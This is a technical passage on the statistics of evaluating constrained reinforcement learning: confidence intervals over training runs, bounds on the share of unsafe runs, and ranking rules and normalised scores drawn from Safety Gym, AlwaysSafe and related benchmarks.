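*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), a study of simulated driving, shades one standard deviation on all its training curves but uses three runs for its easy task, five for the medium one and ten for the hard one. It calculates the standard deviation by dividing by n instead of n − 1, which makes the bands slightly narrower. A 95% t-interval would be 3.0 times as wide as the band for the easy task, 1.4 times for the medium task and 0.75 times for the hard task. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* reports the same kind of standard deviation, mostly over three runs, and multiplying those three-run figures by 3.0 likewise gives the half-width of a 95% t-interval.

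Bands of two standard errors are close to 95% intervals only when there are many runs. Bands of one standard error are much less likely to contain the true mean, and with three runs they do so only 58% of the time. Patterson and colleagues advise against reporting standard errors at all.

Most bands are also pointwise, meaning that researchers compute them separately at each point on the curve. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), for example, applies the bootstrap at each checkpoint, when the experimenter tests the current policy. A pointwise 95% band contains the true average about 95% of the time at any one checkpoint, but it contains the whole true curve less often. If 20 checkpoints were independent, the band would contain all 20 true averages only 36% of the time. Results at neighbouring checkpoints are correlated, so the real figure is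 higher, but the band does not show by how much.

The simplest way to cover the whole curve is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among the intervals. Patterson and colleagues recommend it for comparing several algorithms, and it also works for checkpoints. With 20 checkpoints, each interval needs a confidence level of 99.75%. The multiplier rises from 2.26 to about 4.15 for ten runs, and from 4.3 to 20 for three. These intervals are wider than necessary when neighbouring points are similar, but a pointwise band cannot support the claim that the mean cost stayed within the budget throughout training.

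Choosing a single summary statistic per run before seeing the results avoids the problem. Regret and positive-part violation suit this well because each reduces a whole run to one number.

### Comparing two algorithms

Readers often compare algorithms by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. Non-overlapping intervals are good evidence of a difference, but overlap is not evidence that the algorithms are equal. When both averages have the same standard error, they must be about 41% further apart for their intervals not to overlap than for a confidence interval for their difference to exclude zero.

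If both algorithms use the same seeds, the experimenter can subtract their results seed by seed and compute a confidence interval for the average difference. The costs of algorithm 1 below come from the five runs above.

| Seed | Cost of algorithm 1 | Cost of algorithm 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
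| 5 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

The separate intervals, 0.063 to 0.137 and 0.052 to 0.120, overlap over most of their length. But the interval for the difference is 0.007 to 0.021, so algorithm 2 has the lower mean cost.

Pairing runs by seed narrows the confidence interval only when the same seeds are difficult for both algorithms. In Reveron-Fonseca's study, the agent with a memory succeeded 25.1 percentage points more often, with a paired interval of 20.8 to 29.5. An unpaired interval calculated from the two agents' standard deviations is almost the same, so sharing seeds did very little to narrow it. Patterson and colleagues explain that this often happens because networks of different sizes use different numbers of random draws at the start, so two agents with the same seed can still begin in different states. They suggest using separate seeds for the agent and the environment.

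The number of runs needed depends on the difference to be detected, Δ, and the standard deviation between runs, s. For unpaired runs, a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the difference if each algorithm has about

15.7 · s² / Δ² runs.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) measures an s of 0.05 in its experiments, so detecting a gain of 5 percentage points takes 16 runs per algorithm, and detecting a gain of 2 points takes 99. In the two-branch example with s = 0.03, detecting a difference in mean cost of 0.0125, the size of the optimistic learner's excess, would take 91 runs per algorithm. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, give similar guidance for the t-test and the bootstrap, and warn that error rates can be wrong when the results violate a test's assumptions.

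### How intervals narrowed in the CRAX experiments

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly confidence intervals narrow with more training runs in *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks for safe reinforcement learning designed to run quickly on graphics processors. They trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds each on the easiest level of all eight tasks. They expressed the half-width of each 95% interval as a percentage of the mean final score, then averaged the percentages over algorithms, tasks, and both reward and cost. The average half-width was about 90% of the mean with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five.

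The paper does not state its interval formula, so the last two columns below show how the half-width would change with the number of runs under two possible formulas. Both columns assume that the standard deviation between runs stays the same, and both are scaled to match the reported 22% at five runs.

| Runs | Reported half-width | With the t-multiplier | With a fixed multiplier of 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
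| 2 | 90% | 159% | 35% |
| 3 | 40% | 44% | 28% |
| 5 | 22% | 22% | 22% |

The reported fall is much too steep for a fixed multiplier. It is closer to what a t-interval would give, although the figure for two runs is lower than expected, partly because standard deviations from two runs tend to be too small. Most of the early improvement therefore comes from the multiplier, which falls by a factor of 4.6 between two and five runs because the estimate of the spread becomes more reliable. The standard error falls by a factor of only 1.6 if the spread stays the same.

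Tomilin and colleagues conclude that more than five runs add little on most tasks, and they use ten in their main experiments. But if the spread stayed the same, using 20 runs instead of five would reduce the half-width from 22% to about 8%, with four times the computation.

On the hardest tasks, the half-width was still near 30% at 20 runs, the same figure the paper's appendix gives for ten. Doubling the number of runs should have reduced it to about 20%. Tomilin and colleagues attribute the wide intervals to agents that occasionally fail to learn a useful policy. A few such failures among the later runs would raise the standard deviation enough to cancel the benefit of the extra runs. Intervals this wide can affect conclusions about safety, since a mean cost of 20 would have an interval of 14 to 26, which includes the benchmark's budget of 25.

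Percentages of the mean can also exaggerate uncertainty when the mean is close to zero. On one task, in which a six-legged robot must walk with some feet off the ground, the half-width was 382% with two runs. One of the algorithms earns an average reward of 0.4 on this task, so small absolute differences are large percentages of the mean.

On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20, even though the multiplier for three runs is twice as large, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 did not. For a single normally distributed result, this would happen only about 3.5% of the time. It is much more likely if most runs succeed and a few fail. If one run in ten fails, three runs will all succeed 73% of the time, and their narrow interval then describes only the successful runs.

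A small sample can also contain too many failures. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) reports a task in which each run either succeeds, scoring about −130, or fails, scoring exactly −200. An early test with three seeds had two failures and averaged −178.6, while ten seeds had two failures and averaged −144.9. Neither average is close to the score of a typical run.

### A safe average can include unsafe runs

Suppose 100 runs in the two-branch example produce 98 policies with an expected cost of 0.09 and two with an expected cost of 0.25. The mean is 0.0932 and the standard deviation 0.0225, so the 95% interval is

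0.0932 ± 1.984 × 0.0225/√100, or about 0.089 to 0.098.

The whole interval is below the budget of 0.1, even though two of the policies have a cost two and a half times the budget. With 10,000 runs in the same proportions, the interval would narrow to between 0.0928 and 0.0936, but 200 of the policies would be unsafe.

Averaging over runs lets safe runs offset unsafe ones, just as a signed sum does with episodes. A user who trains the algorithm once gets a single policy, which may be unsafe even if the mean cost over 100 runs is below the budget. Almost all runs can be unsafe in that case. For example, with a budget of 0.1, if 10% of runs cost nothing and the other 90% cost 0.105, the mean is 0.0945.

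In the 100-run example, the interquartile mean would be exactly 0.09 because it leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, including every unsafe run. Many researchers use it because a few extreme runs do not affect it. Patterson and colleagues object that it can discard the failures that matter, such as DQN agents that learn to jump off a cliff in every episode.

The driving study provides a real example of averaging very different runs. On the hard task, its new method reduced the rate of catastrophic episodes from 31.6% to 19.4%. But in 28.6% of the method's episodes, the car incurred no cost and earned very little reward, compared with 5.2% for the standard method. These episodes came mostly from two of the ten training runs. Part of the apparent gain in safety may therefore come from two agents that hardly drove, which the average alone would not show.

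### How common unsafe runs could be when none appears

The proportion of unsafe runs needs its own estimate. Suppose each run has the same probability q of ending with an unsafe policy. The probability that n independent runs are all safe is (1 − q)^n. If q is so large that this probability is below 5%, a result of no unsafe runs would be surprising. Setting the probability equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives the 95% upper bound:

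q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For more than about ten runs, this is close to 3/n. The last column shows how often an experiment would have no unsafe runs if the true rate were 2%, the rate in the 100-run example.

| Runs, all safe | 95% upper bound on the unsafe-run rate | Chance of this result if 2% of runs are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 94% |
| 10 | 26% | 82% |
| 20 | 14% | 67% |
| 59 | 5% | 30% |
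| 100 | 3% | 13% |
| 299 | 1% | 0.2% |

Three safe runs are compatible with an algorithm that fails more often than it succeeds. Confirming that at most 5% of runs are unsafe takes 59 runs without a failure. The upper bound on the unsafe fraction is higher if some runs are unsafe, and two unsafe runs out of 100 give a bound of 6.2%.

*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* gives two-sided Wilson intervals for the proportion of runs that reach a certain phase of a task. When none of 50 runs reaches it, the interval is 0% to 7.1%. This is slightly more cautious than the formula above, which gives an upper limit of 5.8% in this case.

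The bound assumes that the experimenter can tell whether each run is safe. Simulation error makes this difficult when a policy's expected cost is close to the budget. Reveron-Fonseca found a similar problem with a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned its task. Repeating the tests on the same saved policies changed the verdict for 8 of 30 runs, and 76% of the variation in the verdict was test noise. Detecting a gap of 10 percentage points between algorithms would take 93 seeds with this verdict, compared with 11 with the success rate. Testing each run three times would reduce the number of seeds needed for the verdict from 93 to 46. More test episodes therefore help much more with a safe-or-unsafe verdict than with an average.

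The runs must also be new. If a researcher tries many settings and keeps the one with no unsafe runs, those same runs cannot serve as evidence that the setting is safe. *RLDISCOVER* selected the best of many candidate algorithms and tested the winners again with new runs. On seven of nine tasks, the winners scored lower in the new runs than in the runs used to select them.

### Reporting every run

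A list of the individual results is the most useful addition to an average and its interval. For each run, a paper can give the final policy's value and expected cost, the excess cost during training, and the number of test episodes used for the estimates. Readers can then count the unsafe runs and see how far each exceeds the budget. For the 100-run example, a short summary would give a mean cost of 0.093 (95% interval 0.089 to 0.098), two runs over budget (both with a cost of 0.25), and an unsafe-run rate of at most 6.2% with 95% confidence.

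Some recent papers already do part of this. *PAVE* lists the success rate of every seed in its three-run experiments. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* reports averages, the lowest safety rate among its ten runs, and the largest violation in any episode. Patterson and colleagues recommend plotting individual runs and also suggest tolerance intervals, which are ranges that contain a stated proportion of all possible runs with a stated confidence. With 29 runs, for example, an experimenter can be 95% confident that at least 90% of future runs will have a cost no higher than the highest among those 29.

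There is no single correct number of runs. Patterson and colleagues consider five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and warn that even 30 can be too few when results are very uneven. Reveron-Fonseca recommends a short pilot study with repeated tests to find out whether adding runs or adding test episodes would reduce the uncertainty more.

The main obstacle to reliable intervals is the amount of computation they require. Jordan and colleagues estimate that they would take at least 20 to 50 times as much computation as the one, three or five runs common in highly cited papers. They argue that rigorous comparisons will often need more computation than researchers have, and that researchers should also run small controlled experiments to find out why an algorithm works. Faster simulators shorten evaluation considerably. Tomilin and colleagues completed their full evaluation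 of hundreds of runs in two weeks on one graphics processor, and estimate that an older benchmark would have needed almost a year.

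## Judging algorithms by value, cost and intervals together

An evaluator who knows the optimal safe value, and has estimates of value and cost from enough repeated runs, can judge an algorithm by value, cost and intervals together. Simão and colleagues did this in 2021 when they compared several versions of AlwaysSafe with OptCMDP. Their tasks are small enough that a reader can check many of the results by hand.

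### How AlwaysSafe uses a known safety model

OptCMDP, the optimistic algorithm by Efroni and colleagues, plans with the most favourable model that fits its data, including the lowest plausible costs. Its policies can therefore exceed the true budget until it has collected enough data.

AlwaysSafe starts with more knowledge because its user supplies an abstract model, a smaller CMDP that keeps only the features that affect cost. The model may merge two states only if every action has the same cost in both and leads to each merged state with the same probability. In the two-branch task, it merges the costly state and the free state. Simão and colleagues also give the example of a robot arm that can overheat, where an expert can describe how movement heats the motor without knowing where the arm's target is.

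To choose a policy, AlwaysSafe solves a linear program with two linked occupancy measures. One covers the full task, with optimistic rewards and transitions. The other covers the abstract model, whose transitions and costs are known, and the budget applies to this one. The solution provides two policies:

- The abstract policy acts the same way in all merged states. It is safe whatever the agent has yet to learn, but it cannot respond to features that affect only the reward.
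- The ground policy can act differently in merged states. It can earn more, but it may be unsafe because it relies on optimistic transition probabilities.

The experiments compare five ways of using them, which are given descriptive names below. The untested version is a baseline that the paper calls AbsOptCMDP.

| Version | Policy it executes |
|---|---|
| Untested | Always the ground policy |
| Abstract | Always the abstract policy |
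| Tested | The ground policy if it is within budget under the worst plausible transitions, otherwise the abstract policy |
| 90% | As in the tested version, but planning with 90% of the budget |
| Tightening | The ground policy, after lowering the planning budget until the policy passes the test; the abstract policy if this fails |

Suppose the agent in the two-branch task knows only that p is between 0.8 and 1. The ground policy is then the optimistic learner's, which chooses A in the costly state with probability 0.125. The test uses p = 1, which gives a cost of 0.125, so the policy fails. It fails however narrow the interval is, because planning uses the lower end and the test uses the upper end. The tested version can therefore never switch to the ground policy on this task.

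Lowering the planning budget to 0.08 solves the problem, because the agent then chooses A with probability 0.08/0.8 = 0.1, which costs at most 0.1 and passes. At the true p of 0.9, this policy costs 0.09 and earns 0.19, more than the abstract policy's 0.18. As the interval narrows, the tightening version can plan with more of the budget, and its value approaches 0.2. The 90% version passes the test once the interval narrows to about 0.9 ± 0.047, but it would earn only 0.19 even with perfect knowledge of p.

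### The tasks and the measurements

| Task | Horizon | Budget | Episodes | What the abstract model leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-state task | 6 | 3 | 100 | Which state the agent is in |
| Two-branch task | 2 | 0.1 | 5,000 | Which branch the agent is on |
| Cliff walk | 15 | 2 | 5,000 | Nothing |

In the three-state task, the agent can stay where it is, with zero cost and zero reward, or move on, with a cost of 1 and a reward equal to the number of its current state. The cost depends only on the action, so the abstract model has a single state.

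The cliff walk takes place on a grid of four rows and six columns. The start and goal are at opposite ends of the bottom row, with the cliff between them. Each move gives a reward of −1, and falling gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. Cells directly above the cliff cost 2, and the cells above those cost 1. Crossing along the third row from the bottom takes 9 moves at a cost of 4, while the top row takes 11 moves at no cost. The optimal safe policy takes each path half the time, for an expected cost of 2 and an expected value of −10.

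Simão and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times on each task. They estimated the value and cost of each episode's policy from 1,000 simulations and plotted the averages over runs with 95% confidence intervals.

### Reading the two curves as a pair

Each task has two plots with episodes along the horizontal axis. One shows expected value, with a line at the optimal safe value, and the other shows expected cost, with a line at the budget. The regret is the area between the value curve and the optimal-value line. If the value stays at 0.18 for 2,000 episodes of the two-branch task, it is 0.02 below the optimal value in each episode, and the regret is 40. The violation is the area between the cost curve and the budget line wherever the curve is above the line. If the value curve is above the optimal-value line, the algorithm exceeded the budget.

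Averaging over runs does not affect signed regret, but it lets safe runs offset unsafe ones. The area above the budget line in an averaged plot is therefore only a lower bound on the average positive-part violation.

The two curves together also show why a policy falls short. The duality bound splits the gap into two parts:

gap = λ* · (d − C(π)) + inefficiency.

The term λ* · (d − C(π)) is the value of the unused budget, and is negative if the policy is over budget. The inefficiency is the value the policy loses by incurring its costs in the wrong places, and is never negative. In the two-branch task, where λ* = 1, the split is as follows.

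| Policy | Expected cost | Expected value | Gap | Unused budget | Inefficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract policy | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 90% of the budget, p known | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Always B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Optimistic learner | 0.1125 | 0.2125 | −0.0125 | −0.0125 | 0 |

The abstract policy uses its whole budget but wastes some of it by taking A in the free state, where A earns no reward. A larger budget share would not fix this. The 90% policy wastes none of its budget and loses value only because it is too cautious.

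### What each version achieved

| Algorithm | Three-state task | Two-branch task | Cliff walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | Over budget, with value above the optimum | Over budget, then approaches it | Over budget for hundreds of episodes |
| Untested | Within budget, reaches the optimum | Over budget, then approaches it | Not run separately |
| Abstract | Within budget, suboptimal | Within budget, suboptimal | Within budget, reaches the optimum |
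| Tested | Within budget, suboptimal | Within budget, never switches | Same as abstract |
| 90% | Within budget, suboptimal | Within budget, switches after about 500 episodes, suboptimal | Same as abstract |
| Tightening | Within budget, reaches the optimum | Within budget, reaches the optimum | Same as abstract |

Only the tightening version was both safe and eventually optimal on all the tasks. The untested version did equally well on the three-state task without any guarantee, but it violated constraints on the two-branch task, so this result does not generalise.

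Tightening reduces reward at the start of learning. In the early episodes of the three-state task, the agent had so little data that only a very cautious ground policy could pass the test, and this policy earned less than the abstract one. In *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Simão (2023) tried a floor on the planning budget, below which the agent used the abstract policy instead. Regret after 300 episodes was 67.2 without a floor, 42.6 with a floor of about 90% of the budget, and 210.5 when the agent always used the abstract policy.

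A floor did not help on the two-branch task, where the cautious ground policy is already better than the abstract one. Over 10,000 episodes, the abstract policy had a regret of 200.8, almost exactly the 200 that a constant gap of 0.02 per episode would give. The lowest regret with tightening was 12.5. Simão also tested a chain of 20 states in which the agent must explore far from the start to find the largest reward. The tightening version found the optimal policy without exceeding the budget, so tightening did not prevent the necessary exploration in this task.

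AlwaysSafe's lower regret on the cliff walk is only weak evidence that the constraint itself improves learning. The abstract model for this task leaves nothing out, so AlwaysSafe was given all the transitions and costs and had to learn only the rewards, while OptCMDP had to learn all three. Giving OptCMDP the same transition model would show how much of the difference comes from the constraint rather than the extra information.

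The theory behind the tested and tightening versions also does not fully cover the experiments. It guarantees with probability 1 − δ that every policy is safe if the agent's confidence intervals are wide enough to contain the true model. Simão and colleagues used narrower intervals that do not depend on δ, as they explain in the supplement to the 2021 paper. The evidence that these two versions were safe in the experiments is therefore their measured cost. The averaged curves do not show whether any single run went over budget. The abstract version does not depend on these intervals.

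### The safety-first rule

To rank the algorithms, Simão and colleagues use a rule from Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. That paper introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. The rule has two parts:

1. Every agent that fails to satisfy the constraints ranks below every agent that satisfies them.
2. Between two agents that satisfy the constraints and have trained for equally long, one dominates the other if it is better on either return or cost rate and at least as good on the other measure.

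Return is the total reward per episode, and the cost rate is the average cost per step over all of training. Ray and colleagues present this as one of several possible rules and expect others to suit different situations.

Simão and colleagues conclude that all the AlwaysSafe versions dominate OptCMDP and the untested version, and that the tightening version dominates the other safe ones because it generally performs better. The original rule, from Ray and colleagues, instead assesses constraint satisfaction on the final policy and uses the cost rate to account for training. OptCMDP approaches the budget by the end of training, so it might pass that rule's constraint check. Its comparison with the abstract version on the two-branch task would then be undecided, because OptCMDP earns more reward but has a higher cost rate. Simão and colleagues count violations during training, which makes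 more sense for an agent that learns in the real environment.

The other difference is that Simão and colleagues compare safe algorithms on performance alone. By the end of training on the two-branch task, the tightening version earns about 0.2 at a cost of about 0.1, and the 90% version earns about 0.19 at a cost of 0.09. If the 90% version also has the lower cost rate, neither dominates under the original rule. Performance alone is the better criterion if the budget marks the acceptable level of harm. Ray and colleagues themselves argue that reducing cost beyond some point does not make a system usefully safer.

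Their results show how the original rule works in practice. The scores below are relative to PPO, a standard algorithm that ignored the costs, and are averaged over 18 tasks with three runs each. CPO and the two Lagrangian methods are designed to satisfy the constraint.

| Algorithm | Return | Excess over budget | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
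| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

CPO ranks below both Lagrangian methods despite having more than twice their return, because its excess is far from zero. The Lagrangian methods also have nonzero excess, but Ray and colleagues accept averages "within noise of zero", a margin they do not define. The two methods remain unranked because TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian has the lower cost rate. On a recommended subset of six tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian dominates, with a higher return and a cost rate of 0.322 against 0.323. However, with three runs per task, a difference of 0.001 is too small to distinguish the cost rates.

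Later work often still checks the cost limit first and then compares reward. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a successor to Safety Gym, prints results over the limit in grey, results within it in black, and the best reward within it in green. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also compares reward only among methods that meet the limit.

### Small excesses and uncertain verdicts

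A strict cut-off at the budget can rank a nearly ideal policy below a useless one. Suppose a policy in the two-branch task has an expected cost of 0.101 and a value of 0.201. Under the safety-first rule, it ranks below always choosing B, which earns only 0.1. Yet if the agent also has a safe policy with cost C_s, it can remove the excess by using that policy in a fraction

w = (C(π) − d) / (C(π) − C_s)

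of episodes, chosen at random. Always choosing B costs nothing, so w is 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. The resulting mixture costs exactly 0.1 and earns 0.2, twice as much as always choosing B. Comparing policies after this correction is a reasonable way to choose one for deployment, provided that the cost estimates are accurate. It does not undo violations that have already happened during training.

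Sampling error creates a different problem. Applied strictly to estimates, the safety-first rule would classify the optimal policy in this task as unsafe about half of the time, because its expected cost equals the budget. Confidence intervals allow a third verdict:

- The algorithm's mean cost is within the budget if the whole interval is at or below it.
- The mean cost is over the budget if the whole interval is above it.
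- The result is inconclusive if the interval contains the budget.

The five runs in the earlier example, with an interval of 0.063 to 0.137, are inconclusive. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) uses a looser version of this idea and counts it in an algorithm's favour if most of the error range, not just the average, meets the limit.

*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) requires the 95% upper bound on the probability that a recommended plan violates a constraint to be at most 5%. This is stricter than requiring an observed violation rate of at most 5%. With 200 test missions per policy in each scenario, the observed rate could meet the 5% limit with 10 violations, but the upper bound meets it with no more than 4. A policy with a true rate of 3% or 4% will usually fail the stricter test, and the paper calls such a result inconclusive instead of treating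 the policy as unsafe.

If an algorithm's mean cost is exactly at the budget, its interval will nearly always contain the budget, however many runs are added. An evaluator can handle this case by choosing a tolerance before seeing the results. With a tolerance of 0.005 in the two-branch task, the evaluator would accept an algorithm if its interval ended below 0.105. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.03, reducing the half-width of the interval to 0.005 takes about 140 runs, and reliably accepting an algorithm at the budget takes more.

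The safety-first rule also cannot rank algorithms that all exceed the budget. *SafeOR-Gym* first finds the algorithms that no other algorithm beats on both reward and violation, then checks which of them scores best under each of 101 weightings of the two measures. This ranks unsafe algorithms too, but it requires rescaling both measures to between 0 and 1, which can make a large difference in violation look small. *SB-TRPO* (2025) considers a method for the best reward on a task only if its safety probability is at least 50%. The paper aims for no unsafe behaviour at all, so this threshold still admits methods that are far from its goal.

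A task from Simão's 2023 experiments shows that ranking safety first can favour an algorithm that never learns the task well. A taxi must deliver a passenger without running out of fuel, and the budget is zero. The abstract version never ran out, but its model leaves out the passenger's location and destination, so it could not find the optimal policy. OptCMDP and the untested version learned the task after running out of fuel in early episodes. Tightening the budget was not possible because it was already zero. The two algorithms that learned the task are clearly more useful if their early failures happen in a simulator, but if those failures strand real passengers, the better choice depends on how much harm a few failures do.

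### Comparing algorithms that choose controllers

In November 2026, Pandit and colleagues published a comparison in which one algorithm did better on both regret and violation, so no ordering rule was needed. Because their problem is a contextual bandit, the results do not show how the algorithms would perform in a full CMDP, where each action affects later states.

The main test uses the simulated quadrotor described earlier, with a budget of 1.75 cm on average overshoot. Pandit and colleagues compared their method with a primal-dual algorithm and with a scheme by Sarkar and Sinha that keeps a running total of past excess and unused budget. Both baselines set the weight on cost from past results, whereas their method calculates it from scratch in each episode, using the smallest weight that brings the estimated cost within the budget, up to a fixed cap.

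After 200,000 episodes, the average positive-part regret over ten runs was 57 for the new method, 94 for the primal-dual algorithm and 88 for Sarkar and Sinha's scheme. Across the quadrotor and thermostat tasks, the new method's violation was six to nine times lower than the baselines'. The difference in violation matters more here because regrets of 57 and 94 are only about 0.0003 and 0.0005 per episode, both tiny compared with the best safe loss of 0.1245.

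At first, the baselines had lower regret. Their weight on cost starts at zero, so they first chose controllers that tracked well but overshot too far. Episodes in which they beat the best safe policy added nothing to their positive-part regret. They took about 10,000 episodes to settle near the budget, and this phase accounts for more than half of their total violation. The new method settled within 1,000 episodes. An evaluator who compared only regret early in the run would have preferred the algorithms that violated the constraint.

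The baselines' weights also kept fluctuating after settling, with about three times the spread of the new method's, and this added to both their regret and their constraint violation. Their policies exceeded the budget about four times as often as the new method's on the quadrotor and about nine times as often on the thermostat task.

Some of the new method's advantage may come from extra information. It averages its cost estimates over all 600 possible starting states, while the primal-dual baseline defined in the paper's appendix uses only the current one. The researchers tuned every method on separate runs by minimising the sum of regret and violation, which weights a unit of loss and a unit of excess cost equally. A different weighting could have favoured different settings.

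Pandit and colleagues also varied the cap on the weight, in shorter runs of 20,000 episodes. With a cap of 0.1, the thermostat run had a low loss only because it violated the comfort limit, and the same happened on the quadrotor. The quadrotor's optimal multiplier was 1.16, well above the cap, and its average overshoot stayed near 2.0 cm. Its loss was 0.116, below the best safe loss of 0.1245, so its signed regret was about −170. Setting negative gaps to zero would raise the regret to about zero, which would still be an excellent score even though the method never met its constraint.

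On the quadrotor, caps of 5, 10 and 100 gave nearly identical results, ending with a loss of 0.125 and an average overshoot of 1.755 cm, which is 0.3% over the budget. The cap of 0.1 gave an overshoot about 14% over the budget. A strict safety-first rule would therefore reject all four caps and leave them unranked, while a rule with a 1% tolerance would reject only the cap of 0.1.

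## Measures used when the best safe policy is unknown

Regret compares each policy with the optimal safe value V*, but nobody can compute V* for most simulated robots. On these tasks, researchers instead report final scores, ratios to another algorithm's scores, and averages over training.

### Why large tasks have no known optimum

Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021) worked with both kinds of task in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, CAP, learns a model of the environment and adds a penalty to its predicted costs wherever the model is uncertain. It adjusts the penalty's size according to the costs the agent actually incurs.

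The researchers first tested CAP in 100 random grid worlds of 64 cells each. They solved the linear program with the true transition probabilities to find the best safe policy, so they could plot every learner against it. CAP came close to that policy in both reward and cost, and all of its policies were safe in all 100 worlds. Versions with a fixed penalty had average costs within the budget almost from the start, but they kept producing unsafe policies in some worlds.

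The linear program would be far too large for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 state variables and 6 action variables. Dividing the range of each variable into just 10 intervals would give 10²³ combinations of state and action. For this robot, Ma and colleagues therefore report return (total reward), cost, and the number of episodes over the limit.

| Algorithm | Training episodes | Return | Cost (limit 152) | Episodes over the limit |
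|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 100 | 670 | 98 | 0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000 | 1,437 | 151 | 108 |
| FOCOPS | 1,000 | 1,591 | 160 | 203 |
| CAP | 100 | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 |

CAP learned about as good a policy as PPO-Lagrangian in a tenth of the episodes and with far fewer violations. But these figures do not show whether a return of 1,456 is close to the best safe return. PPO-Lagrangian's zero violations after 100 episodes are less impressive because the cost is the robot's speed and the agent had not yet learned to run.

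### Final return and final cost

The most common substitutes are the final return and the final episodic cost, which are the average total reward and average total cost per episode at the end of training. They estimate V and C for the last policy.

Papers differ in which episodes they use for these averages. Tomilin and colleagues run the final policy for 128 evaluation episodes. *SB-TRPO* averages the last 50 training episodes, and Ma and colleagues average the last 10. Averages over training episodes can mix results from several successive policies.

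Final return and cost are suitable measures for an agent that trains in a simulator, where only the deployed policy has to be safe. Unlike regret and constraint violation, they leave out everything that happened earlier in training. An algorithm that exceeded the cost budget in its first 900 episodes can have the same final return and cost as one that never exceeded it.

### The cost rate over training

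Before 2019, some researchers judged safety during training by looking for spikes in cost curves, while others counted how often the agent entered an undesirable state. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) introduced a set of tasks and a standard way to compare how well algorithms avoid costly mistakes while learning. In the accompanying paper, Ray and colleagues recommend reporting final return, final constraint satisfaction and the cost rate, the average cost per step over all of training.

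Ray and colleagues describe the cost rate as a measure of safety regret. They argue that such a measure should count everything the agent did during training, not just its behaviour in separate tests. The cost rate can be computed without V* or extra evaluation episodes.

If every episode lasts H steps, H times the cost rate is the average cost per episode, so over K episodes

K · (H · cost rate − d)

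estimates the signed violation. The cost rate therefore lets safe episodes cancel unsafe ones. In the two-branch example, where H is 2, a policy exactly at the budget has a cost rate of 0.05 on average. So does the learner that alternates between expected costs of 0.05 and 0.15, although half of its policies are unsafe.

*Feasible Actor-Critic* also reports costs per step, but only for the last training iteration, and requires this rate to be at most 10%. Its method reached 6.4% on one navigation task. That figure describes the finished policy, so it is not comparable to a Safety Gym cost rate, which includes the higher costs of early training.

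### What each denominator does to a score

Rewards on different tasks have different scales, so researchers divide them by a reference value before averaging. *Safety-Gymnasium* divides each algorithm's reward by that of PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores costs, and divides each algorithm's cost by the budget. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark with 72 test settings, divides both reward and cost by those of TRPO, which is also standard and ignores costs.

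In the two-branch example, the best policy that ignores the budget has a value of 1.0 and a cost of 0.9. Using it as the reference gives these scores:

| Policy | Value / unconstrained value | Cost / unconstrained cost | Cost / budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal safe policy | 0.2 | 0.111 | 1 |
| Optimistic learner | 0.2125 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| Cautious learner | 0.18 | 0.111 | 1 |
| Always B | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

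The optimal safe policy has a normalised reward of only 0.2 because the reference policy ignores the budget. With a budget of 0.5, the optimal safe policy would score 0.6. A score of 0.2 can therefore be optimal or poor, depending on the budget, which the score does not include.

An unconstrained learner is also an unreliable reference, because it may learn badly. On a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a simple robot pushes a box, the constrained algorithm RCPO earned 5.3 times the reward of unconstrained PPO while keeping its cost within the budget. A ratio this large can dominate an average. Over all 20 navigation tasks, RCPO's mean normalised reward is 0.78 and TRPO-Lagrangian's is 0.64. Without the box-pushing task, the means are 0.55 and 0.63, so the ranking reverses.

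An advantage of dividing cost by the budget is that a score above 1 always means a violation. However, this gives more weight to tasks with small budgets, because exceeding the budget by 5 gives a score of 2 if the budget is 5 but only 1.2 if it is 25. The score is also undefined for a budget of zero, which both *SB-TRPO* and GUARD use.

Averaging these scores over tasks also lets low costs on some tasks cancel violations on others. *Safety-Gymnasium* reports that every safe algorithm kept its average cost within the limit on the velocity tasks, in which robots must run without going too fast. TRPO-Lagrangian's cost averages 0.98 times the limit over the six tasks, but it is 2.38 times the limit on the humanoid task.

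*Safety-Gymnasium* also compares software implementations by dividing average normalised reward by average normalised cost. This ratio favours unnecessary caution. In the two-branch example, the optimal policy scores 0.2/1 = 0.2, while a policy that takes the free reward but uses only half the budget scores 0.15/0.5 = 0.3.

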